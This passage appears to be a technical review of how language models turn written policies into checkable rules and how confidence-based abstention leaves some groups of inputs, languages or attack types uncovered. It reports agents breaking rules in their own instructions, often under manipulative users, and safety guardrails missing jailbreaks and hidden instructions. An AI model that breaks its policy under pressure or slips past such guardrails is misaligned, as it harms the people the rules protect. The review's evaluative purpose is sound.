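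Even the 94 have not been tested clinically, and Paukstys makes no claim about how many events they would detect or how many false alarms they would raise. Paukstys founded Komori Care, the company developing the monitor, and has not released the rules, the prompts or the individual models' answers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the 20 seizure rules that only one model listed are valuable or made up, and the models did make up some citations.

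### Five runs of one pipeline

Voboril's loan-policy study seems to suggest the opposite, since requiring all five extraction runs to agree would have removed only four of its 37 rules. But Voboril used one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with one prompt, and had it read the policy paragraph by paragraph. That leaves much less room for variation than the other project's open request for important rules.

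High agreement between runs shows that a pipeline is repeatable, but its list of rules may still be incomplete. If each run has a 50% chance of finding a certain rule, all five runs will miss it only about 3% of the time. Usually it will appear in some runs and not in others, which would alert the designer. But if the pipeline's instructions exclude the rule, every run will miss it, and the runs will agree perfectly on a list without it, no matter how many there are. ARc's three translators share one policy model, so they would all miss a rule that the model lacks.

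Voboril's pipeline contains a filter that could have this effect. The model first decides whether a paragraph sets a requirement for the content of a loan application. It then discards the paragraph unless it finds the required information in at least one sample application. If the policy required a document that all the sample applications lacked, every run would discard that requirement, even though a policy checker is most useful for requirements that staff routinely overlook. There is no evidence that this happened at the bank, but agreement between the runs could not have revealed it.

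A designer can find such omissions only by comparing the extracted rules with something from outside the pipeline. All five runs found the 16 rules that an expert had called critical. This is a good test only if the expert picked those rules from the policy itself rather than from the extracted list, and Voboril doesn't specify which.

A second comparison used 11 real loan applications in which the bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions, which are permitted departures that staff must document. The checker caught 11 of the 13. Neither miss was due to a missing rule. In one case, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, it failed to identify whether some listed loan conditions belonged to an old loan or the new one. This is encouraging, but the test can't reveal a missing rule that the bank's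 staff had also overlooked.

The list is also complete only for one document. The project left out the 38 other documents that the policy refers to, which cover topics such as collateral and real estate. Voboril ran 396 checks (36 rules on 11 applications), and 25 ended with the verdict "missing information", mainly because the rule referred to a document that the checker couldn't read.

### Requirements that code cannot check

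Models cannot extract some safety rules because nobody has written them down. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents. In 49, the agent receives no safety rules. In another 19, it receives only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven include rules precise enough to check.

The three policies whose requirements the researchers counted were for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant that handles medical records. Taken together, code could enforce 93 of the 126 in-scope requirements, or 74%. For 88 of the 93, simple checks are enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other 33 requirements are of four kinds:

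- Style: a medical assistant must stay neutral and not offer medical judgements.
- Truthfulness: an airline agent must give only information that came from the user or its tools.
- Procedure: the agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Common sense: the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

A designer can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. For the booking procedure, the designer could split the agent into two that work in sequence. For the compensation rule, the researchers suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That is easy to enforce, but it would turn away a customer who writes "I want my money back". The enforced rule then differs from the policy's, so counting the policy's rule as covered overstates rule coverage.

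A requirement that code could enforce may also go unenforced. Of the 34 enforceable requirements in the medical policy, the researchers wrote code for 23, and the benchmark's software already enforced one. The other ten needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Code therefore enforced 24 of the policy's 57 requirements (42%), although in theory it could have enforced 34 (60%).

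The medical policy was itself a small selection of possible requirements. The benchmark, MedAgentBench, came without a safety policy, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 50 requirements. They then ran an automated hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms to the requirements that would prevent them. It produced 5,138 candidates. To keep the work manageable, the researchers drew a random 4%, had a model condense those into 77 requirements, picked 20 at random and split them into single rules. Removing duplicates left 38, which brought the total to 88. Of those 88, 31 were out of scope. Many of the 4,933 candidates left out of the sample were probably repetitive, but any that were not are not counted in the 42%.

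Without the coded checks, agents often broke rules that appeared in their own instructions. GPT-5 violated at least one enforceable rule in 20% of airline tasks, 21% of in-car tasks and 23% of ordinary medical tasks. It did so in 62% of medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. With the checks, all these rates fell to zero.

The zeros follow from the design, because the experiment counted only violations that the checks would have blocked. The in-car benchmark's broader compliance score, which also covers the rest of the policy and relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. So the coded rules removed most, but not all, of the violations this score captures.

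Task completion also rose, from 59% to 72% on the in-car benchmark and from 59% to 67% on the medical one. The researchers suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try a safer way of doing the task.

### An 88-rule medical policy as code

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to raise rule coverage by having language models write the code. Gemini 3 Pro translated the same 88-rule policy into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for access rules. A deterministic checker looked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second model compared the rules with the original text. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further restrictions from the earlier study's hand-written code so that the two sets would be comparable.

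They then replayed recorded runs of the medical agent and counted how many the generated rules would have blocked. With "raw" tools, the agent wrote its own web requests. With "typed" tools, it had a separate tool for each kind of request. "Guarded" tools added the 23 hand-coded checks. A "write" is any attempt to add something to a patient's record.

| Tasks | Tools | Runs that violated the hand-coded rules | Runs that the generated rules blocked | Blocked share of runs with a write |
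|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw | 39.0% | 30.3% | 100% (89 of 89) |
| Ordinary | Typed | 23.0% | 57.7% | 94.0% (79 of 84) |
| Ordinary | Guarded | 0% | 55.7% | 98.8% (85 of 86) |
| Manipulative | Raw | 78.0% | 72.0% | 100% (34 of 34) |
| Manipulative | Typed | 62.0% | 82.0% | 100% (33 of 33) |
| Manipulative | Guarded | 0% | 85.7% | 100% (32 of 32) |

Mondl and colleagues call the figures in the fourth column violation rates and attribute the higher ones to broader coverage of the policy. But the rates are higher only for typed and guarded tools, and a blocked run is a violation only if the rule that blocked it is right. The study has no independent labels to check whether the rules are right. A single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100% throughout the last column, so near-total blocking on ordinary tasks could equally mean that the filter is thorough or that it is unusable.

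The published code suggests some overblocking. Under the policy, an agent that hits a tool error should stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps, but the Cedar version forbids every tool call that follows an error. An agent whose request failed a hand-coded check would then be unable to submit a corrected one. Resubmitting corrected requests is the earlier study's proposed explanation for how its checks helped agents finish their tasks.

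Two other rules interact badly. A rule from the policy forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for that, and a rule from the hand-written code forbids any stated priority except "stat", the medical term for immediate. Together they block an order marked as routine. The second rule fired 280 times in the replays, and the rules copied from the hand-written code account for about a third of all firings.

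The comparison of rule coverage is also less clear than the abstract makes it seem. Mondl and colleagues say that their rules cover "substantially more" of the policy than the 23 hand-coded checks, but they don't say how many of the 88 requirements their rules cover. The code divides the policy into 56 points and labels each Cedar rule with its source. By those labels, 17 of the 56 points (30%) have at least one rule, while the hand-coded checks cover 23 of the 88 requirements (26%). These shares are only roughly comparable because the units differ. The rules for two of the 17 points, restating the patient's identity and confirming a write, also depend on the same yes-or-no signal, and each fired 416 times.

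Four of the policy's eight sections have no code. They cover how the agent presents itself, its clinical reasoning, how it describes its actions and how it refuses misuse. The privacy section lost five of its points, including those against helping to re-identify patients and against releasing health information for purposes other than care. Mondl and colleagues leave these out because they would require a model to judge the text. The rule set starts by allowing every action and then lists exceptions, so the filter allows whatever the omitted points would have forbidden.

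Some enforced rules are much weaker in code than in the policy. For example, the code checks that the agent uses health information only for patient care by looking for the words "patient care" in a field of the agent's own request.

### People, rewriting and feedback

*SAGE* sends doubtful rules to people instead of dropping them. After a language model extracts rules from a company's guidelines, another model call scores each rule from 1 to 5 on clarity, completeness and three other qualities. If every score is at least 4, the system approves the rule. A score of 2 or 3 on any quality sends the rule to a reviewer, and only a score of 1 leads to rejection. Under these thresholds, the system sent 28.6% of the rules to reviewers and rejected none. A separate step later removed 117 duplicates.

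The best evidence for this arrangement concerns the rules that people don't see. Experts labelled 300 rules without knowing the scores, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 93.3%. From the reported precision and recall, it seems that the experts faulted about 70 of the rules and the judge approved about 14 of those, so roughly one faulty rule in five would have bypassed review. *SAGE* doesn't report how many rules the reviewers approved, corrected or deleted, so the value of the review itself is unknown.

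Reviewers of extracted rules also can't notice a rule the model never extracted unless they reread the source. *SAGE* therefore has a model look for gaps in the approved rules and write a question about each one. A person's answer can then become a new rule. The model wrote 1,040 questions. This is one of the few mechanisms in these systems aimed directly at missing rules, but the blind test covered only the rules, not the questions.

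VERIMED, the system described in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, treats disagreement between translations as a fault in the original requirement. It translated each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times, and for 12 of them the translations were not all equivalent. A filter that required all five translations to agree would have dropped these 12, leaving rule coverage at 81%.

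VERIMED instead uses a solver to find a situation that the translations treat differently. For example, one requirement sets a limit for detecting air in the blood line at flow rates of 0 to 200 millilitres per minute, and another sets a limit for 200 to 400. The translations disagreed about a flow rate of exactly 200. The model then rewrites the sentence to resolve the disagreement, and the process repeats until all five translations match. After rewriting, all 12 requirements passed.

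This shows that the new sentences are clearer to the model, but not that they are right. The same model identified the ambiguity and chose how to resolve it, and it could translate a wrong choice the same way all five times. The system gives the rewritten text to the user for review, but the experiment measured only whether the translations matched. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't directly measure faithfulness to the original intent.

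Translations can lose part of a requirement's meaning and still match. VERIMED's logic describes the machine's current state, so it can only approximate a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped". Five translations can match perfectly even though each has lost the word "remains". An error may not cause a contradiction either. When the researchers put a fault into each of the 64 requirements in turn, every altered set remained consistent. They detected 63 of the faults by comparing the altered rule with the original translation, but a designer can't catch a fault this way if it is in the original translation.

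A third approach starts with no rules and learns them from experience. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert each action of an agent into a fixed record, with fields such as the type of data and the recipient. It then applies rules to the record, one of which might block sending confidential data to anyone outside the company. If no rule applies, the formal policy abstains.

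When feedback later reveals the right decision, VEPA adds the case to a list of failures if the policy decided wrongly or didn't decide at all. Abstentions therefore count as failures here, though they don't lower the soundness rate. A model proposes new rules to fix the failures, and a deterministic check rejects any that contradict existing rules. On three benchmarks, the share of new actions decided by the rules grew to about 80%, 89% and 88%.

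Nguyen and colleagues also tested a hybrid system, in which a language model judged every action that no rule covered, with the relevant rules as context. On a mixed stream from all three benchmarks, the hybrid did better than the same model judging everything alone, and better than two guardrails that learn from feedback by storing written notes. Among the systems described here, this is the most direct evidence that a fallback works, because the score includes the cases that the rules left undecided. But the score is for the whole system, so the judge could be considerably less accurate on the uncovered actions than the system is on average.

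VEPA keeps a new rule inactive until it has enough supporting cases: 13 if no feedback contradicts it, about 32 if one case does and about 51 if two do. In the experiments, feedback covered half of all actions. A rule that applies to one action in a hundred would therefore need about 2,600 actions to collect 13 supporting cases, but the largest of the three benchmarks has 1,476. Rules against rare dangers may stay inactive for the whole test, or for years in a deployment with few actions. Removing the requirement lowered the average score slightly, so the requirement seems to help with common cases. For rare and serious dangers, a person would have to activate the rule without waiting for supporting cases.

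### Keeping what any model finds

A designer who fears missing rules more than invented ones can take the union of the models' lists. Suppose a policy has 100 prohibitions. Each of three models finds any given prohibition with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, and also invents three that appear on no other list. The expected results are:

| Prohibitions kept | Genuine | Invented |
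|---|---|---|
| On all three lists | 72.9 | 0 |
| On at least two lists | 97.2 | 0 |
| On any list | 99.9 | 9 |

Requiring two votes out of three looks best here only because the models miss rules independently. If some rules are much harder to find than others, as the medical project suggests, requiring a second vote loses more rules. In that project, each model listed about 72% of the 695 candidates on average. If every candidate had been equally easy to find, about 6% would have been listed by only one model, but 17% were.

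In the medical library, requiring unanimity would have kept 238 of the 650 entries. Requiring three votes would have kept 435, requiring two would have kept 538, and taking the union would have kept all 650. For the loan policy, the union would have added only one rule to the 36 that Voboril kept.

Invented prohibitions are also more likely to be noticed than missing ones, because a person whose legitimate request is blocked can complain, while a harmful action that gets through may go unnoticed. This favours the union for prohibitions, as long as someone has time to deal with the complaints. For lists of permitted actions, the intersection is the cautious choice. Many invented rules could still make a filter so obstructive that its users switch it off, a risk that Mondl and colleagues also mention. Paukstys in effect used the union to collect candidates and a human reviewer to sort them,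 which avoids both extremes but makes the result depend entirely on that reviewer.

Even the union can't include a rule that every model missed, and agreement between models doesn't show how many such rules there are. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed from the number that turned up only once or twice, and the same method gives a rough sense of how many rules were missed. In the medical project, 118 candidates came from only one model each and 110 from exactly two, so a standard formula gives an estimate of at least 47 more that all four models missed. That estimate is too high if many of the single-model candidates were made up.

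*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses a union to score a tool that helps engineers look for hazards. The tool analysed its own design, and a safety principle counted as rediscovered if the analysis by either of two models contained matching wording. A pair of strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 26 of the 29 principles. A weaker pair recovered 15, so their union still missed almost half. The better models found more, but these totals don't show how much the second model in each pair contributed. The scoring also only searches for phrases, so it doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

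The tool has another defence against omissions, which doesn't depend on voting. For each action that a part of the system can take, it creates four empty entries, one for each way the action can be unsafe, such as happening too late. The model must fill in every entry or explain why it doesn't apply, and a reviewer can check the explanation. This can't help if the model leaves an action off the original list.

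Tetteh and colleagues also found that apparent disagreement can come from how the findings are compared. An early version of their tool matched findings by identifier and reported total disagreement, because the two models had given the same components different names. The current version matches findings that share enough words. Comparing meanings instead raised the share of matching losses, hazards, unsafe actions and constraints by 43 to 61 percentage points.

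Comparing rules poorly harms an intersection much more than a union. Suppose one model reads an expense policy and writes "no payment without a receipt", while another writes "reject claims lacking proof of purchase". An intersection based on shared words would drop both rules because they have no words in common, leaving the company without a receipt rule that both models had found. A union would keep both, and the company would check for the receipt twice.

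## Groups of inputs on which the filter rarely answers

A missing rule leaves a whole class of cases unchecked. A filter on verdicts can likewise leave a whole class of cases undecided, and its average figures may give no hint of this. Suppose a filter receives 900 inputs of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind:

| Inputs | Answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
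| 900 common | 800 | 8 | 88.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 rare | 20 | 4 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| All 1,000 | 820 | 12 | 82.0% | 1.5% |

If the filter abstained on every rare input, its overall coverage would fall only to 80% and its selective risk would improve to 1%. A designer who tunes the threshold on the bottom row therefore has a reason to let it do so.

### When abstention widens a gap

Later studies of this problem build on Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. Each combination of answer and cue formed a group, and the worst group was the one with the lowest accuracy when the classifier answered everything. They then made the classifiers abstain below a confidence threshold and raised it step by step. Average accuracy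 improved on all five datasets, but the worst group often did not benefit:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as abstention rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
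| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube rather than the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and their condition may still be undiagnosed.

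Even on MultiNLI, abstaining widened the accuracy gap between groups. When the classifier went from answering every input to answering half of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The worst group's error rate went from 1.5 times the other group's to five times.

Jones and colleagues explain this with margins. An answer's margin is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold of 1, the filter abstains on every margin between −1 and 1, so only confident right answers and confident wrong ones remain. If the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

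| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage at threshold 1 | Accuracy of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% |

Abstention cuts the first group's error rate by nearly three quarters but the second's by only about a fifth. In the third group, the confident answers are mostly wrong, so a stricter threshold raises the error rate. Jones and colleagues prove that when a group's margins follow a bell curve or one of many other symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if the model is right at least half the time and falls otherwise. This fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%, but doesn't explain Waterbirds or the X-rays, where the worst group started above 50% but had lopsided margins.

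Abstention stopped causing most of this harm when the groups started with similar accuracy. Jones and colleagues retrained the classifiers with a method that minimizes the worst-performing group's loss. That group's accuracy then improved consistently as abstention rose, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Equal accuracy may not be enough by itself, because the result depends on the full distribution of margins in each group, and retraining had also made those distributions more alike. The method also requires a group label for each training example.

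### One threshold for 51 languages

Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how language models' coverage varied across languages in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They took 1,000 short requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and had three commercial services pick the user's intent from a list of 59. The filter acted if the service gave its top choice a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise sent the request to a person.

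For "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right intent in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. Only the English speaker got an automatic response. The overall results show the same pattern:

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
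| Coverage, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Highest selective risk in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| English requests answered correctly but deferred | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| Swahili requests answered correctly but deferred | 32% | 33% | 24% |

All 50 other languages had lower coverage than English on all three services. Lower accuracy explains only part of the gap. Among requests that a service got right in both languages, the English version still cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. The test requests were originally written in English, which might have favoured English, so Yao and colleagues also tried requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. The English translations cleared the threshold more often than the originals, by 25 to 33 percentage points.

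An auditor who checked only selective risk would have found little wrong on these requests. On a harder task, judging how two sentences relate, gpt-6-luna's selective risk reached 29% in Urdu. A small open model had coverage of 71% to 83% in every language on that task, so an auditor who checked only coverage would have passed it, but its selective risk was as high as 34%.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on exam questions translated into 16 African languages. On average, a model could answer 7.6% of them while keeping its error rate at or below its error rate on all the English questions. It could have answered 50.8% if its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Low accuracy and poor ranking therefore each account for about half of the lost coverage.

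Grimbly also tested agreement among repeated samples, the signal many filters in earlier sections use. For the three models tested with both 10 and 40 samples per question, no level of agreement brought the error rate down to the English rate, so coverage under this requirement was zero. It is unclear how much of this is due to the models' confidence being weaker in these languages and how much to the questions being harder for them.

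Telling a model that a question may have no answer can also affect some languages more than others. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), such a warning made several multilingual models detect unsolvable maths problems about equally well in English, French and Greek, but they wrongly declined solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English.

### Separate thresholds and other repairs

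Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, fitted to a selective risk of 5%, but English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. Confidence predicted correctness less well in those languages, and moving the threshold doesn't change that. Grimbly found that recalibrating the probabilities doesn't either, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

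Separate thresholds also need labelled examples in every language. With 300 examples per language, Yao and colleagues could certify a 5% limit in 63% of trials on one service, 55% on another, and only 11% on gpt-6-luna.

Translating requests into English first narrowed the gap more. At the 0.9 threshold, the gap on requests answered correctly in both languages shrank to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. But with thresholds fitted to the same 5% risk, English coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher.

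Conformal guarantees hold only on average, so a designer might calibrate each group separately. This can raise a neglected group's containment rate, the share of answer sets that include the right option, but often by making the sets larger. In one test from *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst group's average set grew from 1.08 options to 1.28. A filter that acts only on single-option sets then abstains more. Yao and colleagues found that separate calibration brought gpt-6-luna's containment rate to its target in every language on average. However, it also widened the gap in the share of single-option sets between English and the lowest language from 30 points to 51. Rounding in the service's probabilities caused part of that increase.

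Changing the confidence score may help on one dataset and do harm on another. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that match images to text, setting the threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of images. When they measured confidence as the top answer's lead over the runner-up, coverage for the least-answered group on Waterbirds was 13 to 22 points below overall coverage. Using the top answer's raw score instead reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall selective risk by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the worst group's selective risk by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it didn't reduce the shortfall.

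Sahoo and colleagues also compare each score with one that they made partly random. A filter that abstains at random does so at the same rate for every group, so adding noise alone can narrow a coverage gap, but it also causes more errors. A new score is worth adopting only if it gives a better combination of gap and risk than added noise does.

### The people who receive the deferred cases

A group of inputs with low coverage depends mostly on the fallback. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption that people decide deferred cases as they would without AI. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. An AI system scored each cause. One group of clinicians saw every score, including the wrong ones.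 For the other group, the system replaced all the wrong scores and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you".

These are the results for the causes whose scores the system would hide:

| | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have read the system's silence as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so the order could have contributed to the results. Still, the comparison is a reason to measure how people handle cases a filter sends them, instead of assuming they perform at their usual level.

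Jabbour and colleagues did not compare groups of patients. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) use hypothetical cases of credit and criminal sentencing under UK law to consider what happens when a model abstains mainly on certain groups. If a lender has less data on some groups, its model will be uncertain about them more often. Their applications then go to a loan officer who works without the model, which can mean longer waits and less consistent decisions. Other applicants get a decision made with the model's help.

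The threshold is the same for everyone, but UK law can treat it as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender would have to show that abstention is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and a court would ask whether a less discriminatory method was available. Sargeant and colleagues suggest one such method, showing the officer the uncertain prediction with a warning, which keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the information in the prediction.

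They make a legal argument and have no experiment showing that warnings improve decisions. They acknowledge that an officer might use the warning as a reason to reject someone the model would have approved, and they cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. Jabbour and colleagues' results are also evidence against showing predictions that are likely to be wrong, though the clinicians in that study saw such predictions without a warning.

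### CorrectGuard

Safety filters need the same scrutiny. A guardrail is a filter that labels inputs to an AI system as harmful or harmless. Many commercial guardrails return the label without a confidence score, and privacy rules may forbid staff to read the inputs and check the labels. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) therefore trains a separate correctness model to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision is right. An operator can accept the decisions with high estimates and send the rest to a stronger checker.

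Faulkner and colleagues ran three open guardrails on 13 public datasets of jailbreaks, hidden instructions, attempts to extract secrets, and harmful and ordinary requests. They used the datasets' labels to record whether each decision was right. They trained the correctness model on 12 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every dataset had served as the test. This imitates a system receiving a new kind of traffic.

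They report the results as risk–coverage curves. To draw one, they sort all decisions from highest to lowest correctness score, keep a growing share from the top, and plot the share of kept decisions that are wrong against the share kept. At the right-hand end, the filter keeps every decision, so its risk equals the guardrail's own error rate, which was between 33% and 44% for the three guardrails on the pooled data. A useful score keeps the curve low for as long as possible.

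For the guardrail Qwen3Guard, a correctness model built on Qwen2.5-7B kept about 36% of decisions when 10% of those kept were wrong, and 60% when 20% were wrong. At the first setting, the operator must find another way to check nearly two thirds of the traffic. Faulkner and colleagues took these figures from the test results, which don't guarantee the same error rates on new traffic.

### Thirteen datasets in one curve

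Each curve pools all 13 test datasets, and Faulkner and colleagues publish no curves for individual datasets or types of attack. Seven of the datasets contribute 6,000 inputs each and together make up 90% of the 46,505 inputs. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two sets of plainly harmful requests, contribute 920 in total, or 2%.

At 36% coverage, the filter keeps about 16,700 decisions, of which about 1,670 (10%) are wrong. If it kept every decision on the 920 harmful requests and all of them were wrong, those errors would account for only 5.5 percentage points of the 10% risk. If it abstained on all 920, pooled coverage would be at most two points lower than if it kept them. Neither case is likely, but both are consistent with the curve.

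Pooling datasets can also make a correctness model look better at finding errors than it is. Suppose a guardrail is wrong on 5% of one dataset and 50% of another of equal size. A correctness model that scores every input in the first dataset above every input in the second, and ranks inputs at random within each, will keep half of all decisions at a risk of 5%, but none of those decisions will be on the harder dataset. Its scores separate the easier dataset from the harder one, but don't separate right decisions from wrong ones within either.

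The published averages show signs of this. The correctness model that kept the most Qwen3Guard decisions at 10% risk was fairly weak within individual datasets, where it scored a right decision above a wrong one 64.7% of the time on average (chance is 50%). A model built on Phi-4 reached 73.2% but kept fewer decisions on the pooled data. On only 7 of the 13 datasets, the first model predicted whether Qwen3Guard was right more accurately than a baseline that assumes it always is.

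Faulkner and colleagues took their test design from Fomin (2026), *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin trained detectors of malicious prompts and compared their accuracy on new examples from the training datasets with their accuracy on datasets left out of training. On the six datasets that allowed this comparison, the drop varied by dataset, from 1 to 25 percentage points. Fomin warns that the pooled result understates the problem, because easy sets of harmless prompts show almost no drop and lower the average. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guardrails' performance varied substantially across risk categories.

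### An audit by group

These findings call for an audit that reports coverage and selective risk together for each group, with counts and intervals. For the filter at the start of this section, it would look like this:

| Inputs | Coverage | 95% interval | Selective risk | 95% interval | Sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 of 900 (88.9%) | 86.7–90.8% | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 0.5–2.0% | 100 |
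| Rare | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 13.3–28.9% | 4 of 20 (20.0%) | 8.1–41.6% | 80 |

The intervals show where a group's true error rate plausibly lies. They use the Wilson method, as do Sahoo and colleagues, who don't report a group's selective risk if the filter answered fewer than 25 of its inputs. Under that rule, the table would give no risk for the rare group, but it should still show the count of 20, because the lack of answers is the main finding.

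Low coverage also makes a group harder to audit. At 20% coverage, the auditor needs about 295 rare inputs to get the 59 error-free answers that certify a selective risk of 5%. If only one input in ten is rare, a random sample would have to contain about 2,950 inputs, so collecting rare inputs deliberately takes less work.

The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results. For a safety filter, the groups could include languages, types of attack and sections of the policy. Categories of rules matter too, because models can disagree more about some than others, as they did about seizure rules in the medical project.

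Another useful measure, from Yao and colleagues, is the share of inputs that the model would have answered correctly but the filter deferred. It equals accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective risk), where accuracy is the share of inputs the model would get right if it answered everything. If accuracy were 60% for the rare group, the filter would have deferred 44 right answers and delivered 16 per 100 inputs. A high share of deferred right answers suggests that a better confidence score could help the group, while a low share means the model itself needs to improve.

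Finally, the auditor should follow a sample of deferred cases from each group to the final decision and record how long each decision took and whether it was right. This could also expose deliberate misuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could cite uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

In the example, if a clerk decides every deferred case and gets 10% of them wrong in both groups, the whole process makes 18 errors on the 900 common inputs (2%) and 12 on the 100 rare ones (12%). If the clerk instead gets 30% of the deferred rare inputs wrong, perhaps because they are in a language the clerk reads poorly, the rare group's error rate rises to 28%, but the filter's coverage and selective risk stay the same.
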